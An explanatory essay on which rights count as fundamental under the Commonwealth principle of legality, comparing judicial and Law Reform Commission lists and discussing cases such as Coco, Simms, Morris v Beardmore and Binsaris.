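# Which rights count as fundamental under the Commonwealth principle of legality

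## What is the principle of legality, and what turns on a right being on the list?

The principle of legality is a rule for interpreting statutes. Courts in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries presume that Parliament does not take away fundamental rights unless a statute does so expressly or by necessary implication, meaning that its words and purpose compel that reading even though it is not spelled out. Varuhas (2020), in *The principle of legality*, says more briefly that only clear statutory words can oust basic common-law norms. Neither formulation specifies which rights or norms it covers, and no statute lists them. Judges have built the list case by case, and they disagree about what belongs on it.

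### Statutes, common law and the limits of a court's power

Common law is law made by judges' decisions rather than by statute. A court settles a dispute and gives its reasons, later courts follow them, and after enough cases there is a rule. Many of the protections that people in these countries think of as their rights began this way. A statute overrides any common-law rule it conflicts with, so the argument in court is usually about what the statute means and whether it conflicts with the rule.

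Judges begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in light of the whole statute and its purpose. They describe this as a search for what the legislature intended, by which they mean the intention they can fairly attribute to Parliament from the text and its background, rather than a thought that every member shared. That background includes the courts' own habits of interpretation. Chen explains in *The Principle of Legality* that judges assume Parliament knows these habits and drafts its laws with them in mind.

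UK courts, unlike American ones, cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, even if it overrides an old right. *Mechanisms of Constitutional Review* (Reed, 2026), a paper by the President of the UK Supreme Court, attributes this to the country's lack of a codified constitution and to the sovereignty of Parliament, its most fundamental rule. Judges can set aside laws of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, whose powers the UK Parliament has limited by statute. The same judges also sit as the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries with written constitutions. In that role they struck down a Trinidad and Tobago law that denied bail to everyone charged with murder. Reed points out that if it had been a UK Act, they would have had to leave it to Parliament to amend.

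Australian courts strike down statutes that breach the country's written constitution, but that constitution contains few rights. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2016), in an inquiry into laws that encroach on traditional freedoms, counted four that the text expressly protects, among them freedom of religion and jury trial for some federal offences. It also listed the requirement of just terms when the Commonwealth takes property, and a few limits that the High Court has found to be implied, such as the freedom of political communication. The constitution does not protect most common-law rights. The Commission quotes Robert French, then Chief Justice, who thought it "self-evidently beyond the power of the courts" to preserve a common-law freedom that a parliament, acting within its constitutional powers, has removed in clear language.

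So in both countries a judge can usually protect a common-law right from a statute only by interpreting the statute. That is possible only if its words allow more than one meaning.

### From improbability to political cost

English judges read some statutes narrowly to protect liberty long before anyone spoke of a principle of legality. *Historical Origins of the 'Principle of Legality' in British Public Law* (Hooper, 2024) cites Lord Coke, who wrote in 1610 that courts should read powers of imprisonment strictly. In Australia, the usual starting point is the High Court's decision in *Potter v Minahan* (1908).

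James Minahan was the son of a Victorian woman and a Chinese man. His father took him from Victoria to China when he was about five, and he came back some 26 years later. Under the Immigration Restriction Acts, an immigrant had to pass a dictation test by writing down a passage of at least fifty words that an officer read out. Minahan said he could not write the passage, and a constable charged him with being a prohibited immigrant. The prosecution argued that anyone who enters Australia is on the face of it an immigrant.

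Justice O'Connor consulted four dictionaries and concluded that an immigrant, in ordinary speech, leaves a home in one country to settle in another, so a person who is coming home is not an immigrant. He then asked whether anything in the Act gave the word a wider meaning, and relied on Maxwell's textbook on statutes. Maxwell had written that it was "in the last degree improbable" that a legislature would infringe rights or overthrow fundamental principles without expressing that intention with "irresistible clearness". He added that a court that gave general words their widest sense merely because they could bear it would be giving them a meaning the legislature had not intended. O'Connor assumed that Parliament had not meant to remove the right of an Australian-born member of the community to leave the country and return, since it had not done so by express terms or necessary implication.

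The presumption played a fairly modest part in this case, since O'Connor had already reached his reading from the dictionaries and used Maxwell only to support it. Justice Isaacs agreed that the charge should fail, because the officer had not administered the test properly, but he found it hard to see how the presumption applied. Parliament had excluded "any person" who failed the test, not "any alien person" or "any person not born in Australia", and Isaacs thought that a court had no authority to add the qualification. Judges still disagree about whether very broad words show that the legislature meant everyone or that it was not thinking about the awkward case.

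The best-known modern statement of the principle of legality is Lord Hoffmann's in *Reg. v. Home Secretary, Ex p. Simms* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The case concerned prisoners who wanted journalists to investigate their convictions. Lord Hoffmann said that Parliament can legislate against fundamental rights, but it "must squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". General or ambiguous words are not enough, because their full implications may go unnoticed in the democratic process. Courts therefore presume that "even the most general words" are subject to the basic rights of the individual, unless express language or necessary implication shows otherwise. Lord Steyn said in the same case that the presumption applies even when the text is unambiguous.

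O'Connor and Hoffmann arrive at nearly the same rule for different reasons. O'Connor bases the presumption on likelihood: legislatures seldom mean to do such things, so this one probably did not. Hoffmann's reason is accountability, which would apply even if a judge felt fairly sure what the government of the day had wanted. Chen discusses Brendan Lim's argument that courts have replaced the first rationale with the second while presenting the two as continuous, but concludes that the older one has not been overtaken, at least not yet. Some evidence supports Lim. In 2004 Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia wrote that the improbability of Parliament's overriding rights in general words is a legal value, which courts respect and acknowledge Parliament to respect, rather than a factual prediction that a survey could confirm or refute. The argument continues in Britain. Public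 Law for Everyone's *Taking the constitution seriously* (2025), a reply to Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court, attributes its disagreement with him about the principle to a larger one over whether parliamentary sovereignty should dominate everything else in the constitution.

### Two steps and an inspector

In practice, courts reason in two steps. They first ask whether the statute affects a right, freedom or principle that triggers the presumption. If it does, they ask whether the words are clear enough to override it.

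An imaginary Food Safety Act has one line on questioning: "an inspector may require any person to answer any question". Anyone who refuses can be fined. An inspector asks a restaurant owner whether he knowingly served spoiled meat, and a truthful answer would convict him. At common law, the privilege against self-incrimination protects him from having to give answers that could convict him. Must he still answer under the Act?

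Suppose first that the privilege is a trigger. The power plainly affects it, so the court moves to the second step and looks for clear words. "Any person" and "any question" are very broad, but under Lord Hoffmann's formula breadth is not enough. The line covers whom the inspector may ask and what about, but not whether a person may refuse to answer because the answer would incriminate him, and perhaps nobody in Parliament thought about that. The Act remains fully in force, but the court will read the line as subject to the privilege, an exception that does not appear in the text. The owner must still tell the inspector who supplies his meat and how cold he keeps his refrigerators, so far as those answers could not convict him, but he may refuse the question about the spoiled meat.

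If the courts had never counted the privilege as a trigger, the second step would not arise. The judge would read the line as she would any other, and "any question" would mean any question. She would still consider the purpose of the Act, so a kitchen inspector could hardly demand answers about the owner's marriage. She might also start from the milder assumption, which Maxwell's textbook records too, that a statute leaves the general law alone outside its own scope. But a question about spoiled meat falls within the scope of a Food Safety Act, so the owner would have to answer it or pay the fine.

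The same ten words of statute have produced opposite results, and the only thing that changed was the list of fundamental rights. Whether a right is on the list determines who loses when Parliament has not dealt with the point. The inspector loses if the privilege triggers the principle of legality, and the owner loses if it does not.

Parliament can still override a right that is on the list. It could remove the privilege expressly by adding that nobody may refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination. If it instead added only that prosecutors may not use the answers at a trial, that would suggest a necessary implication, since there would be little reason to bar the use of incriminating answers if nobody had to give them. The owner's lawyer would reply that the clause also protects people who answered without knowing that they could refuse, and if the court accepted that, the implication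 would not be a necessary one. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, the presumption also has little force where encroaching on the right is a clear object of the statute.

On Hoffmann's account, the presumption ensures that somebody has to write the extra line and a minister has to defend it. This assumes that the drafter knew the line was needed. Meagher (2014), in *The Principle of Legality as Clear Statement Rule*, argues that courts can legitimately insist on clear words only if Parliament has clear notice, beforehand, of the rights that they will protect in this way. He quotes Sir Philip Sales, now Lord Sales, to the effect that a court undermines the intention it claims to serve if it narrows the natural meaning of Parliament's words to protect a right of which Parliament was not squarely on notice. Lack of notice is not much of a worry for the privilege against self-incrimination,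 which any competent drafter has heard of, but it is a serious worry for a right that a court first recognises, or first defines with any precision, in the same case where it applies the presumption.

The two steps also apply to rules that ministers make under statutory powers. Lord Hoffmann treated this as the point decided in *Simms*. Courts can hold such rules invalid, unlike Acts of the UK Parliament, so the presumption can work in the government's favour. If a court reads a broadly worded prison rule as subject to basic rights, the rule remains valid and only the minister's wider use of it is unlawful.

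### Why the list carries different weight in the two countries

The UK's Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect to the European Convention on Human Rights in domestic law, requires courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible, whether or not those rights are on the common-law list. Australia has no national bill of rights, although some states and territories, including Victoria, have their own human rights statutes.

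Before the Human Rights Act came into force, Lord Hoffmann expected section 3, its interpretive provision, to enact the principle of legality as a rule of construction. Section 3 has turned out to be stronger than that. Reed cites a 2004 case in which the House of Lords accepted that section 3 may require a court to depart from a statute's unambiguous meaning. The statute let a tenancy pass to someone who had lived with the dead tenant "as his or her wife or husband", and the judges read those words to include a same-sex partner. Where no reading compatible with Convention rights is possible, a court may make a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the statute in force. According to Reed, Parliament has always responded by amending the law.

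If the courts left the privilege off the common-law list, an English restaurant owner's lawyers could therefore still rely on the Convention's guarantee of a fair trial. The list still matters to him, though less, because the Convention does not cover everything that the common law protects, and Parliament could repeal the Human Rights Act like any other Act. Under an Australian federal statute, his lawyers would have little beyond the Constitution's few guarantees. Meagher calls the principle of legality the primary means by which Australian judges protect rights, and a right that they leave off the list will often have no other protection against a broadly worded federal Act.

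## Who has written the list down, and what is on it?

Most attempts to write the list down come from Australian judges speaking or writing outside court. James Spigelman, then Chief Justice of New South Wales, published an article on the principle of legality in 2005 and, as Meagher recounts, expanded on it in lectures in 2008. According to the NSW Bar Association's *Speeches to note* (2008), he gave them at the University of Queensland between 10 and 12 March, and the first was titled "The Common Law Bill of Rights".

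Spigelman argued that Australian courts already had many separate presumptions about what Parliament does not intend, and that together these served some of the purposes of a bill of rights. He said the protection of fundamental rights was largely "secreted within the law of statutory interpretation". Smith (2010), in a review of the published lectures, *Statutory Interpretation and Human Rights*, gives examples of the rights protected: free speech, property, personal liberty, freedom of movement, equal treatment of religions, and the criminal-law protections that ensure a fair trial. Spigelman may have counted others.

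One of Spigelman's illustrations involves the dictation test that James Minahan faced. In 1934 the Australian government tried to keep out Egon Kisch, a left-wing Czechoslovak journalist on his way to a congress in Sydney. Officers could give the test in any European language, and they chose Scottish Gaelic because Kisch was good at languages. He failed, but the High Court held that Scottish Gaelic was not a "European language" under the Act. Spigelman said that the result affirmed freedom of movement, though the majority had reached it by "orthodox steps of statutory interpretation". The case shows that ordinary interpretation can protect movement, but it is weak evidence that movement was already on a list. Smith adds that the common law did little for the non-European migrants whom the Act was designed to exclude.

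### From a country report to two Chief Justices

Robert French, Chief Justice of the High Court, set out a longer list, which he called non-exhaustive, in a Sydney speech, *The Common Law and the Protection of Human Rights* (French, 2009). He repeated it in London in *Human Rights Protection in Australia and the United Kingdom* (French, 2012). Nine entries came from the ten listed in *Australia*, a country report by the legal scholar Jennifer Corrin (Corrin, 2009). French added liberty and freedom of speech and movement. He also added procedural fairness (the duty to hear a person, without bias, before a decision that harms their interests), which was the one entry he had left out from Corrin's list.

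Corrin cites cases for every entry, but their support varies a good deal, which a reader can't see from the list alone. For vested property rights (rights that somebody already holds), she cites High Court decisions from 1904 and 1984. For equality of religion, she cites a single 1985 judgment of the New South Wales Court of Appeal. For the right to a lawyer when accused of a serious crime, she cites *Dietrich v R* (1992). The Australian Law Reform Commission describes that case more cautiously, saying the High Court held that an accused person without a lawyer might, in some circumstances, be denied a fair trial.

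Susan Kiefel, who followed French as Chief Justice, repeated his list in *Human Rights Without an Enacted Statement of Rights* (Kiefel, 2020), an essay for a book marking the retirement of New Zealand's Chief Justice, Dame Sian Elias. She added open justice, freedom from retrospective criminal laws, the requirement that a crime involve a guilty mind, and several parts of the criminal process, including the presumption of innocence, the right to silence and the right to examine witnesses. She also drew on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for the right to refuse medical treatment and the partial protection that the law of trespass gives against unreasonable searches.

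The description of the list became more confident as it passed from French to Kiefel. In 2012 French introduced the entries as "what might be called rights said to exist at common law". Kiefel described the same entries as rights and freedoms that the common law considers fundamental. The difference matters because the principle of legality protects fundamental rights, and French did not argue in his speech that each of the nine borrowed entries is fundamental.

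### The Commission's terms of reference

When the government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission to inquire into Commonwealth laws that encroach on traditional rights, it supplied its own list. The list has nineteen named entries and a final one for laws that interfere with "any other similar legal right, freedom or privilege". The entries describe things a law might do, such as "reverse or shift the burden of proof" or "authorise the commission of a tort", because the Commission's job was to find such laws and decide whether they were justified.

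Personal liberty is not among the nineteen, although it is one of the oldest concerns of the common law. The omission probably matters less than it seems. False imprisonment is a tort, so a statute that lets officials detain people would usually authorise what would otherwise be a tort, and the final entry is wide enough to include liberty. But anyone who treated the nineteen as a complete list of fundamental rights would miss one of the clearest examples.

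The Commission wrote that there is no settled list of the rights that the principle of legality protects, and that the principle gives some protection to "almost all" of those in its terms of reference. For examples, it cited Justice Heydon of the High Court, who had named 22 in *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011). His list includes several that the other lists lack, such as the freedom to trade and the power of superior courts to stop lower courts and tribunals from exceeding their jurisdiction.

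The Commission's work on one listed right gives some idea of how widely Commonwealth statutes encroach. *Burden of Proof*, a chapter of its 2015 interim report, starts from the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt, then spends about fourteen pages on laws that reverse the burden, including provisions in the Criminal Code, tax and copyright law, bail rules and civil statutes. These headings show that encroachment is spread across many fields of law, including some that have little to do with crime. They do not give a rate, such as the share of Commonwealth Acts that touch a listed right.

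None of these lists binds a court. Spigelman's is in an article and lectures, French's in speeches, Kiefel's in a commemorative essay, and the Commission's in instructions to an advisory body. Heydon's is in a judgment, but it is a string of examples, and a later court would have to look at the cases behind each one.

### The lists side by side

The table groups similar entries, so Heydon's habeas corpus (the procedure for challenging a detention) counts under personal liberty. "Part" marks a narrower entry, such as French's right to a lawyer in the row for a fair trial. The Spigelman column has only the examples in Smith's review, so a dash there does not mean that Spigelman rejected the right. The last column gives the number of lists that include each entry, in full or in part.

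| Right, freedom or principle | Spigelman (2008) | French (2009, 2012) | Heydon (2011) | Commission (2015) | Kiefel (2020) | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of speech | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Freedom of movement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Property | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Fair criminal trial | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Personal liberty | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | 4 |
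| Freedom or equality of religion | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 4 |
| Access to the courts | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Procedural fairness | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Legal professional privilege | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Privilege against self-incrimination | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Presumption of innocence and burden of proof | – | – | part | yes | yes | 3 |
| No retrospective criminal offences | – | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
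| Guilty mind as an element of crime | – | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Limits on government immunity | – | yes | – | yes | yes | 3 |
| Freedom from trespass and other torts | – | – | part | yes | part | 3 |
| Open justice | – | – | yes | – | yes | 2 |
| No retrospective change to rights generally | – | – | yes | yes | – | 2 |
| No appeal from an acquittal | – | – | yes | yes | – | 2 |
| No extension of criminal statutes by a court | – | yes | – | – | yes | 2 |
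| Freedom of association | – | – | – | yes | – | 1 |
| Personal reputation | – | – | – | yes | – | 1 |
| Limits on delegating power to make law | – | – | – | yes | – | 1 |
| Freedom to trade | – | – | yes | – | – | 1 |
| Jurisdiction of the courts | – | – | yes | – | – | 1 |
| Silence, knowing the charge, examining witnesses | – | – | – | – | yes | 1 |
| Refusing medical treatment | – | – | – | – | yes | 1 |

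Only four of the 26 entries are on every list, and another six are on four lists. The agreement is also weaker than these counts suggest, because Kiefel copied French, who had copied Corrin. Corrin's selection may therefore account for any entry that French and Kiefel share. The overlap between Heydon's list and the Commission's terms is better evidence of agreement, since they share entries that French did not mention, such as the rule against appeals from an acquittal. Religion is missing from Heydon's list, and its place on French's and Kiefel's lists rests on that 1985 judgment, at least going by Corrin's citations.

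Some of the differences between the lists are only about labels. French quotes the human rights scholar Peter Bailey on how a common-law freedom comes about: "The single instances come first; the 'freedom' follows as a kind of title." Meagher cites a similar remark by John Doyle QC, that the right to a fair trial could be described as the object of a number of quite distinct rules. Judges decided cases about delay, evidence and legal representation, and the general name came later. Kiefel lists several of those rules separately, while the terms of reference have a single entry for the principle of a fair trial, which may account for most of the difference between those two lists. Other differences are about substance. Freedom of association and personal reputation appear only on the Commission's list.

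French's single list of rights hides a difference in kind between two entries and the rest. The two are freedom from the extension of a criminal statute "by a court" and from the extension of governmental immunity "by a court". They bar judges from stretching a statute beyond its words, whereas the entries on speech or property may require a judge to read general words more narrowly than their ordinary meaning.

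The lists also go out of date. French pointed out that the common law of Australia did not recognise native title, the rights of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in their traditional land, until 1992. Courts nevertheless apply the presumption to it, even when they read statutes passed many decades earlier. A drafter in 1950 would not have found native title on even a complete list of the rights then recognised. None of the five authors names it separately, although it fits under property.

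### Parliament's own list

In 2011 the Commonwealth Parliament adopted a definition of human rights for its own use. The Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act requires every bill to come with a statement on whether it is compatible with human rights, and it created a joint committee to examine bills and Acts. The Act defines human rights by reference to seven United Nations treaties, which, by a count French quotes, contain well over 100 rights and freedoms. This gives ministers and drafters an official checklist, but judges do not use it when they apply the principle of legality. The checklist overlaps with the rights judges protect under that principle, though the Commission warns that a common-law right and its treaty counterpart may differ in scope.

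This partly answers Meagher's worry that Parliament lacks notice of what the courts will protect, since a drafter who has checked a bill against the treaties will have noticed many of the same problems. It does not help with a protection that exists mainly at common law. In 2016 the Commission suggested that Parliament could write the principle into the Acts Interpretation Act as a clear statement of support for it. That would settle whether courts should apply the presumption, but not which rights it covers, unless Parliament also listed them.

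### Candidates in England

England has no official list of common-law rights comparable to the Commission's terms of reference. The Human Rights Act lists Convention rights. Beyond those, English judges speak of constitutional rights. In the Metric Martyrs case, about traders who sold goods in imperial measures, Lord Justice Laws referred to "rights of a constitutional character recognised by the common law". French thought that he "may have pushed the envelope" of the principle, and in any case the phrase does not specify which rights qualify.

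Scholars have instead examined the candidate rights. The first part of *Common Law Constitutional Rights* (Elliott and Hughes, 2020), a collection of essays by public lawyers, has seven chapters on the content of these rights. They cover bodily integrity, access to justice, property, privacy, freedom of expression together with the right to vote, freedom of assembly and association, and equality.

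Four of the seven titles contain a question mark. Tom Allen's is "A Constitutional Right to Property?", and Kirsty Hughes's chapter on privacy adds "Waiting for Godot?", after the play in which Godot never arrives. Gavin Phillipson's, on assembly and association, begins "Searching for a Chimera?", and Colm O'Cinneide asks whether equality is a core principle or "'Mere' Rationality". Natasa Mavronicola's title on bodily integrity has no question mark but refers to both "the Mythology and the Reality". Some of these authors may well conclude that the right they discuss is fundamental, but the editors plainly did not think they were describing a settled body of rights.

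Three of the subjects are missing from all five Australian lists: privacy, the vote, and equality other than between religions. Corrin says that Australian common law does not recognise a right to privacy, and Meagher reports only a suggestion by Spigelman that anti-discrimination statutes may one day lead the courts to recognise a right not to suffer discrimination. Conversely, no title in the English book names legal professional privilege, the privilege against self-incrimination or freedom of movement. The lists probably differ because English scholars want to know how much of the Convention the common law could supply if the Human Rights Act were repealed, so they look hardest at the rights that are least secure without the Act. The Australian lists begin from what judges had already decided in cases about warrants, trials and land.

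## Why are liberty, land and bodily integrity the least disputed entries?

People could sue over all three long before judges spoke of fundamental rights. Unless a law authorises it, walking onto someone's land without permission is trespass, locking someone up is false imprisonment, and hitting or gassing someone is battery. Lawyers call these rights claim-rights, meaning that each one places a duty on other people that the holder can enforce by suing.

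According to Varuhas, the presumption first protected rights of this kind. The early cases he cites date from 1881 to 1981. Four concern land, one concerns goods and one concerns personal liberty.

This history leaves judges with much less to do at the first of the two steps. Centuries of decisions establish what counts as an entry onto land, who may complain and what the excuses are, so a judge knows the content of the right before she reads the statute, whereas to protect privacy she would have to define it herself. Drafters also know what the right to land covers, which removes most of Meagher's worry about notice.

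The old actions also require the official to show some authority for what he did. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the King's messengers had searched a writer's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant. Lord Camden said that "No man can set his foot upon my ground without my licence", and that a defendant who admits the entry must show that "some positive law has empowered or excused him". The High Court of Australia started from this passage in *Plenty v Dillon* (1991), where police officers had gone onto a South Australian farm to serve a summons, against the farmer's wishes. The Court held that they had trespassed, because the statute on serving summonses gave them no power to enter private land. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The common law protection of real property* quotes Justice Brennan's statement in an earlier case that the rule "applies alike to officers of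 government and to private persons".

An interest appears on every list only if people can sue to protect it and judges also think it important. Defamation has protected reputation for centuries, yet only one of the five Australian lists, the Commission's terms of reference, includes reputation. Nobody seriously doubts that it is important not to be locked up or beaten. The importance of land rights is more open to argument, at least when an owner complains only that he cannot build what he likes.

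### Listening devices and breath tests

*Coco v The Queen* (1994) is the leading Australian case. Queensland's Invasion of Privacy Act 1971 made it an offence to record private conversations with a listening device, but exempted police officers who had a Supreme Court judge's approval. Police investigating Coco obtained an approval that also purported to let them enter premises to install the devices. They did so, and prosecutors used the recordings at his trial. The Act dealt with using a device but had no provision about entering a building to install one, so the issue was whether the judge could authorise the entry.

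Entering private premises without consent is trespass, so the High Court did not need to recognise a new right before applying the presumption. It found no express authority to enter, because a power to approve the use of a device does not expressly include a power to approve entry without consent.

That left necessary implication, which was the prosecution's better argument. A bug usually has to be inside the room, so a power to use one seems to be of little use without a power to plant it. The Court accepted that it could imply a power if the provision would otherwise be inoperative or meaningless. But police can sometimes listen without trespassing, for instance from a neighbouring building, so the provision could operate without a power of entry. Entry would make the power much more useful, but that was not enough to imply a right to enter. All seven judges sat, and the Court reversed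 the Queensland Court of Appeal, according to the case database Queensland Judgments.

In *Coco v R*, four of the judges wrote that an intention to interfere with fundamental rights "must be clearly manifested by unmistakable and unambiguous language" (quoted in O'Grady 2014), in the passage that later courts usually quote. They also said that the legislature must show that it has both turned its attention to curtailing the right and decided to curtail it. General words seldom show this, because they are usually ambiguous on that point. Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in the later case of *Simms* is similar.

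In the English case *Morris v Beardmore* (1980), the House of Lords considered a police entry into a home. Beardmore's car hit another vehicle at 10.45 one evening, and he went home. About an hour and a half later, three uniformed police officers arrived, and his son let them in. Beardmore refused five requests to come downstairs and sent his son to tell the officers that they were trespassers. They went up to his bedroom and told him to take a breath test. He refused, and they arrested him.

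The Road Traffic Act 1972 let a constable demand a breath test if there had been an accident on a road or in another public place, the constable reasonably believed that the person had been driving, and the constable was in uniform. The officers met all three conditions. The magistrates nevertheless dismissed the charges, reasoning that a constable who trespasses stops being a constable in uniform. On appeal, the Divisional Court held that the only conditions were those in the Act and that Beardmore could sue the police for trespass.

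The House of Lords sided with Beardmore. Lord Diplock noted that the Act already authorised several things that would otherwise be torts, such as making a driver blow into a device and detaining him while he did so. Parliament had set careful conditions for those, but it had not authorised anyone to enter a home against the occupier's will. Lord Scarman put the point in terms of fundamental rights. According to a case note on *Morris v Beardmore*, he said that police powers should curtail other people's rights no further than Parliament has expressly authorised, except in the rare case of a necessary implication. He added that judges should not use "their ingenuity in the field of implication" to extend those powers.

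According to the same note, Scarman also thought the right of privacy fundamental. But the decision did not depend on that right, because the police had committed an ordinary trespass. The case is therefore weaker authority for privacy than for land.

In both cases officials had a clear power to do one intrusive thing but committed a separate tort in order to do it, and the courts required separate authority for the tort. This requirement can defeat a prosecution however strong the evidence is. An Irish judge complained of it in *DPP v McCreesh*, another case about a driver who got home before the police caught up with him. He thought legislation was clearly warranted, and noted that the British Parliament had changed the law soon after *Morris*, in section 25 of the Transport Act 1981.

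In April 1981 an MP told the Commons that a person's home "needs to be defended", but that drivers should not be able to use a golf club or other private property as an excuse to break the law (Hansard, 1981). The 1981 Act let constables enter premises, by force if necessary, in some of these cases. Parliament had to choose which ones, and Lord Hoffmann later said that the presumption was meant to make it do roughly that.

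### Detention and force

*Williams v The Queen* (1986) shows how the presumption works for personal liberty in Australia. Tasmanian police arrested Williams for burglary and held him until the next day while questioning him about other burglaries. The state's Justices Act required them to bring an arrested person before a justice as soon as practicable. The High Court held that police may not detain a person merely to question him, although a generous reading of the Act could have allowed time for questioning. Justices Mason and Brennan accepted that this made the investigation of crime harder, but left it to Parliament to change the rule. In 1995 Tasmania passed an Act allowing detention for questioning, within limits.

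In *Welsh Ministers v PJ* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a clinician could not use a community treatment order to deprive a patient of his liberty. Such an order allows a psychiatric patient to live outside hospital, subject to conditions and the risk of recall. PJ's conditions required him to live in a care home, where staff watched him so closely that he was not free to leave. The Mental Health Act lets the clinician in charge set conditions that are necessary or appropriate for purposes such as treatment and safety, and the Court of Appeal had held that this included, by necessary implication, a power to deprive him of his liberty. Lady Hale, for the Supreme Court, disagreed because general words were not enough to authorise interference with the right to be free, and because other parts of the Act dealt with detention in detail, with safeguards that a community order lacked.

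Clear statutory words can still override the right to liberty. In *Al-Kateb v Godwin* (2004), a majority of the High Court held that the Migration Act required the detention of a stateless man until his removal from Australia, even if no country would take him. In 2023, however, the Court held that such detention breaches the Constitution.

Bodily integrity is harder to find on the lists under its own name. The Australian lists cover it under entries on torts or medical treatment. The case law supports it more firmly, and the High Court of Australia's *Binsaris v Northern Territory* (2020) is a good test of how much the presumption adds.

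On 21 August 2014 Jake Roper, a detainee at the Don Dale Youth Detention Centre in Darwin, got out of his cell into an exercise yard, broke windows and damaged property. The superintendent called in prison officers from an adult jail. After a warning, one of them sprayed CS gas, a form of tear gas, until Roper gave up. The gas also reached four other detainees in their cells. Two of them had been smashing up their cell and throwing concrete, while the other two were playing cards. All four sued for battery.

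The Northern Territory accepted that using the gas was a battery unless some law authorised it. It relied mainly on the Youth Justice Act, which requires a superintendent to "maintain order" and keep everyone safe, gives him the powers "necessary or convenient" for doing so, and delegates those powers to prison officers he calls in an emergency. The trial judge found the use of gas reasonable and necessary, and two courts decided for the Territory. The High Court unanimously reversed them.

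The judges agreed on the result but relied on the presumption to different degrees. Justice Gageler quoted *Coco* and held that the powers were too general to authorise what would otherwise be a tort. Justices Gordon and Edelman reached the same conclusion from the Act as a whole, which bars physical violence as a means of discipline, limits the use of handcuffs and has separate rules for youths and adult prisoners. They wrote that the appeals "do not turn on engaging or applying any wider principle". Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Keane relied mainly on the prisons and weapons legislation, which let prison officers use approved weapons in a prison, and a youth detention centre is not a prison.

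Only one of the five judges expressly used the rule from *Coco*, but all five treated the use of the gas as a battery that needed statutory or common-law authority. They differed over how to look for that authority, which does not put the right itself in doubt. The case is some evidence that the presumption adds little when a statute is detailed. If the statute were a single line, like the imaginary Food Safety Act, a judge would have less context to rely on and the presumption would matter more.

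Gageler also went further than the others on one point. Prison officers on duty have the powers of police officers, and he thought that these did authorise the use of gas against Roper, who was breaching the peace, but did not protect the Territory from claims by the four bystanders. He compared *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1965), in which the House of Lords held that the Crown had to pay for property it had lawfully destroyed in wartime to keep it from the enemy. He reasoned that if the public benefits from harming a bystander, the public should bear the cost, so official necessity might justify the act without defeating the bystander's claim.

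Because battery is an old action, the detainees also had a remedy with familiar rules. In *Austral v Northern Territory* (2026), the High Court of Australia settled the damages nearly twelve years after the event. The judge who first assessed them had awarded each detainee $200,000 in exemplary damages, which punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate a victim, but the Territory's Court of Appeal had removed that award. By five to two, the High Court restored exemplary damages at $50,000 each, which brought each detainee's total to between $70,000 and $100,000. Gageler, by then Chief Justice, dissented on whether to restore them but would have agreed to the lower figure had the question arisen. By that stage the dispute was about how serious the wrong was, and nobody contested that bodily integrity counted as a fundamental right.

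### Taking property and limiting its use

According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *A common law principle* (2016), the common law has long regarded property rights as fundamental. But courts protect some kinds of property much more strongly than others.

The protection is strongest when government takes land. In *Clissold v Perry* (1904), Clissold had fenced off land near Sydney that belonged to someone else and let it to tenants. About ten years later the New South Wales government took the land for a school and argued that it owed him nothing because he was only a trespasser. The High Court held that statutes like this one should not be read as taking away vested interests unless the intention is plain, and that possession gave Clissold an interest good against everyone except the true owner. The Privy Council agreed. The case is striking because his claim was so weak. Tort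 law already allowed a possessor to sue a stranger who entered the land, and that was enough to entitle him to compensation.

In *R & R Fazzolari v Parramatta City Council* (2009), landowners objected to the purpose of a compulsory acquisition, not to a lack of compensation. The council wanted to acquire land in the centre of Parramatta for a redevelopment and pass it to a developer. The Local Government Act barred it from compulsorily acquiring land for resale unless the owner consented. The High Court rejected the council's argument that its arrangement with the developer fell outside this ban. Chief Justice French said that where a statute allows more than one reading, courts choose the one that interferes least with private property. He traced this approach to Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law.

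Parliament can take property without compensation if the statute is clear enough. After *Burmah Oil*, the UK Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation recognised in that case and applied to claims that had already arisen. Australia's constitutional requirement of just terms does not bind the states. In *Durham Holdings v New South Wales* (2001), the High Court refused leave to appeal to a coal owner who argued that the state could not take its coal without adequate compensation. Owners therefore often have only the presumption to protect them against a state.

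The principle of legality protects a landowner much less when government only limits what he may do with his land. In *Westminster Bank v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1971), a local authority refused a bank in Beverley planning permission to extend its building because the authority might later want to widen the road. It could have protected the road under highways legislation instead, but would then have had to compensate the bank. The bank argued that the authority could not use the planning system to avoid paying compensation. The House of Lords disagreed because Parliament had provided two ways to stop the extension, one with compensation and one without, and had not told authorities to prefer either.

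Private-law history suggests that liberty, land and bodily integrity are the least disputed entries because the presumption, at least in its older form, depends on whether an interference would otherwise be a tort, not on how much the person loses. A council that bulldozes a wall needs a defence to an action for trespass, but a council that refuses planning permission has not entered anyone's land or touched anyone's goods. The owner loses a freedom to build, but the refusal breaches no duty owed to him. He may well lose more money than a farmer does when a constable crosses his field.

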